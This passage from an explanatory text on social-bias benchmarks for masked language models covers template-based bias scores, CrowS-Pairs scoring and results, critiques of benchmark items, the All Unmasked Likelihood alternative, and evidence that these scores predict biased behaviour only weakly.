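and the bias score is the difference between the associations of "he" and "she". Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.05 when "programmer" is visible, and 0.30 and 0.10 when it is hidden. The associations are $\ln(0.40/0.30) \approx 0.29$ and $\ln(0.05/0.10) \approx -0.69$, so the bias score is 0.98. The model prefers "he" by 8 to 1 in the full sentence, but it already prefers "he" by 3 to 1 without the occupation.

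The association is the CPMI of the two words, so hiding "programmer" and measuring how it depends on "he" might give a different value. The association also depends on the template, since "___ works as a programmer" can have a different baseline.

CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia, Vania and colleagues published in 2020, uses 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers instead of templates. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion and age. In one pair, a discovery is described as one "you wouldn't expect" from a female astrophysicist, and the other sentence has "male" in place of "female". The test leaves the word for the group visible and hides each of the shared words in turn. With $U$ for the shared words, the score of a sentence $S$ is

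$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log p(u \mid S_{\setminus u})$$

where $S_{\setminus u}$ is the sentence with $u$ hidden. Leaving "female" and "male" out of the sum prevents the more common word from winning because of its frequency. If the sentence about the woman scored −20.1 and the one about the man −20.6, the pair would count as stereotyped. The final result is the share of such pairs, and the benchmark treats 50% as unbiased. BERT scored 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT, another variant of BERT, 67.0%. Since only the sign of each difference counts, a negligible preference has the same weight as a strong one.

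### Faults in the items and the score

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined CrowS-Pairs and three other bias benchmarks and found serious problems in many items. In some pairs, it is unclear what the stereotype is or whether it harms anyone. In others, the sentences differ in more than the group, or swapping the groups produces a statement that makes little sense, so the model may prefer one sentence because it is more natural. An unbiased model need not score 50% on such items, so neither 50% nor 60% has a clear meaning as a score.

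Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Unmasking the Mask*, object to the masks themselves, which remove context and make the input less natural. Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood, gives the model the whole sentence and averages the log probabilities it assigns to the words already there:

$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log p(w_i \mid S)$$

This change removes missingness bias but lets the model copy each word from the input. BERT was trained to do this on the tokens that its training program left unchanged, but the probabilities will often be close to 1, so the comparison may depend on very small differences. The change also doesn't fix a badly written pair.

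### Whether the scores predict biased behaviour

A bias score is most useful if models with higher scores also treat people less fairly in practice. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing Isn't Enough!*, compared masked language models' bias scores with the bias they showed on tasks after fine-tuning, and found only a weak correlation. This may be partly because fine-tuning can add biases from the new training data or change how the model uses existing ones. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that the scores often disagree with each other and depend heavily on the choice of templates and words.

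*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from generative models. It compared short standard tests of gender and occupation bias with longer, more realistic outputs, such as bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and language exercises. Scores on the short tests had no significant correlation with bias in the longer texts, and the model that scored as least biased on the short tests was the least biased in the longer texts no more often than chance. The study covers one kind of bias and does not use CrowS-Pairs, so it is only indirect evidence about masked-sentence scores. It is still relevant because its short tests, like Kurita and colleagues' templates, measure which gendered words a model associates with an occupation.
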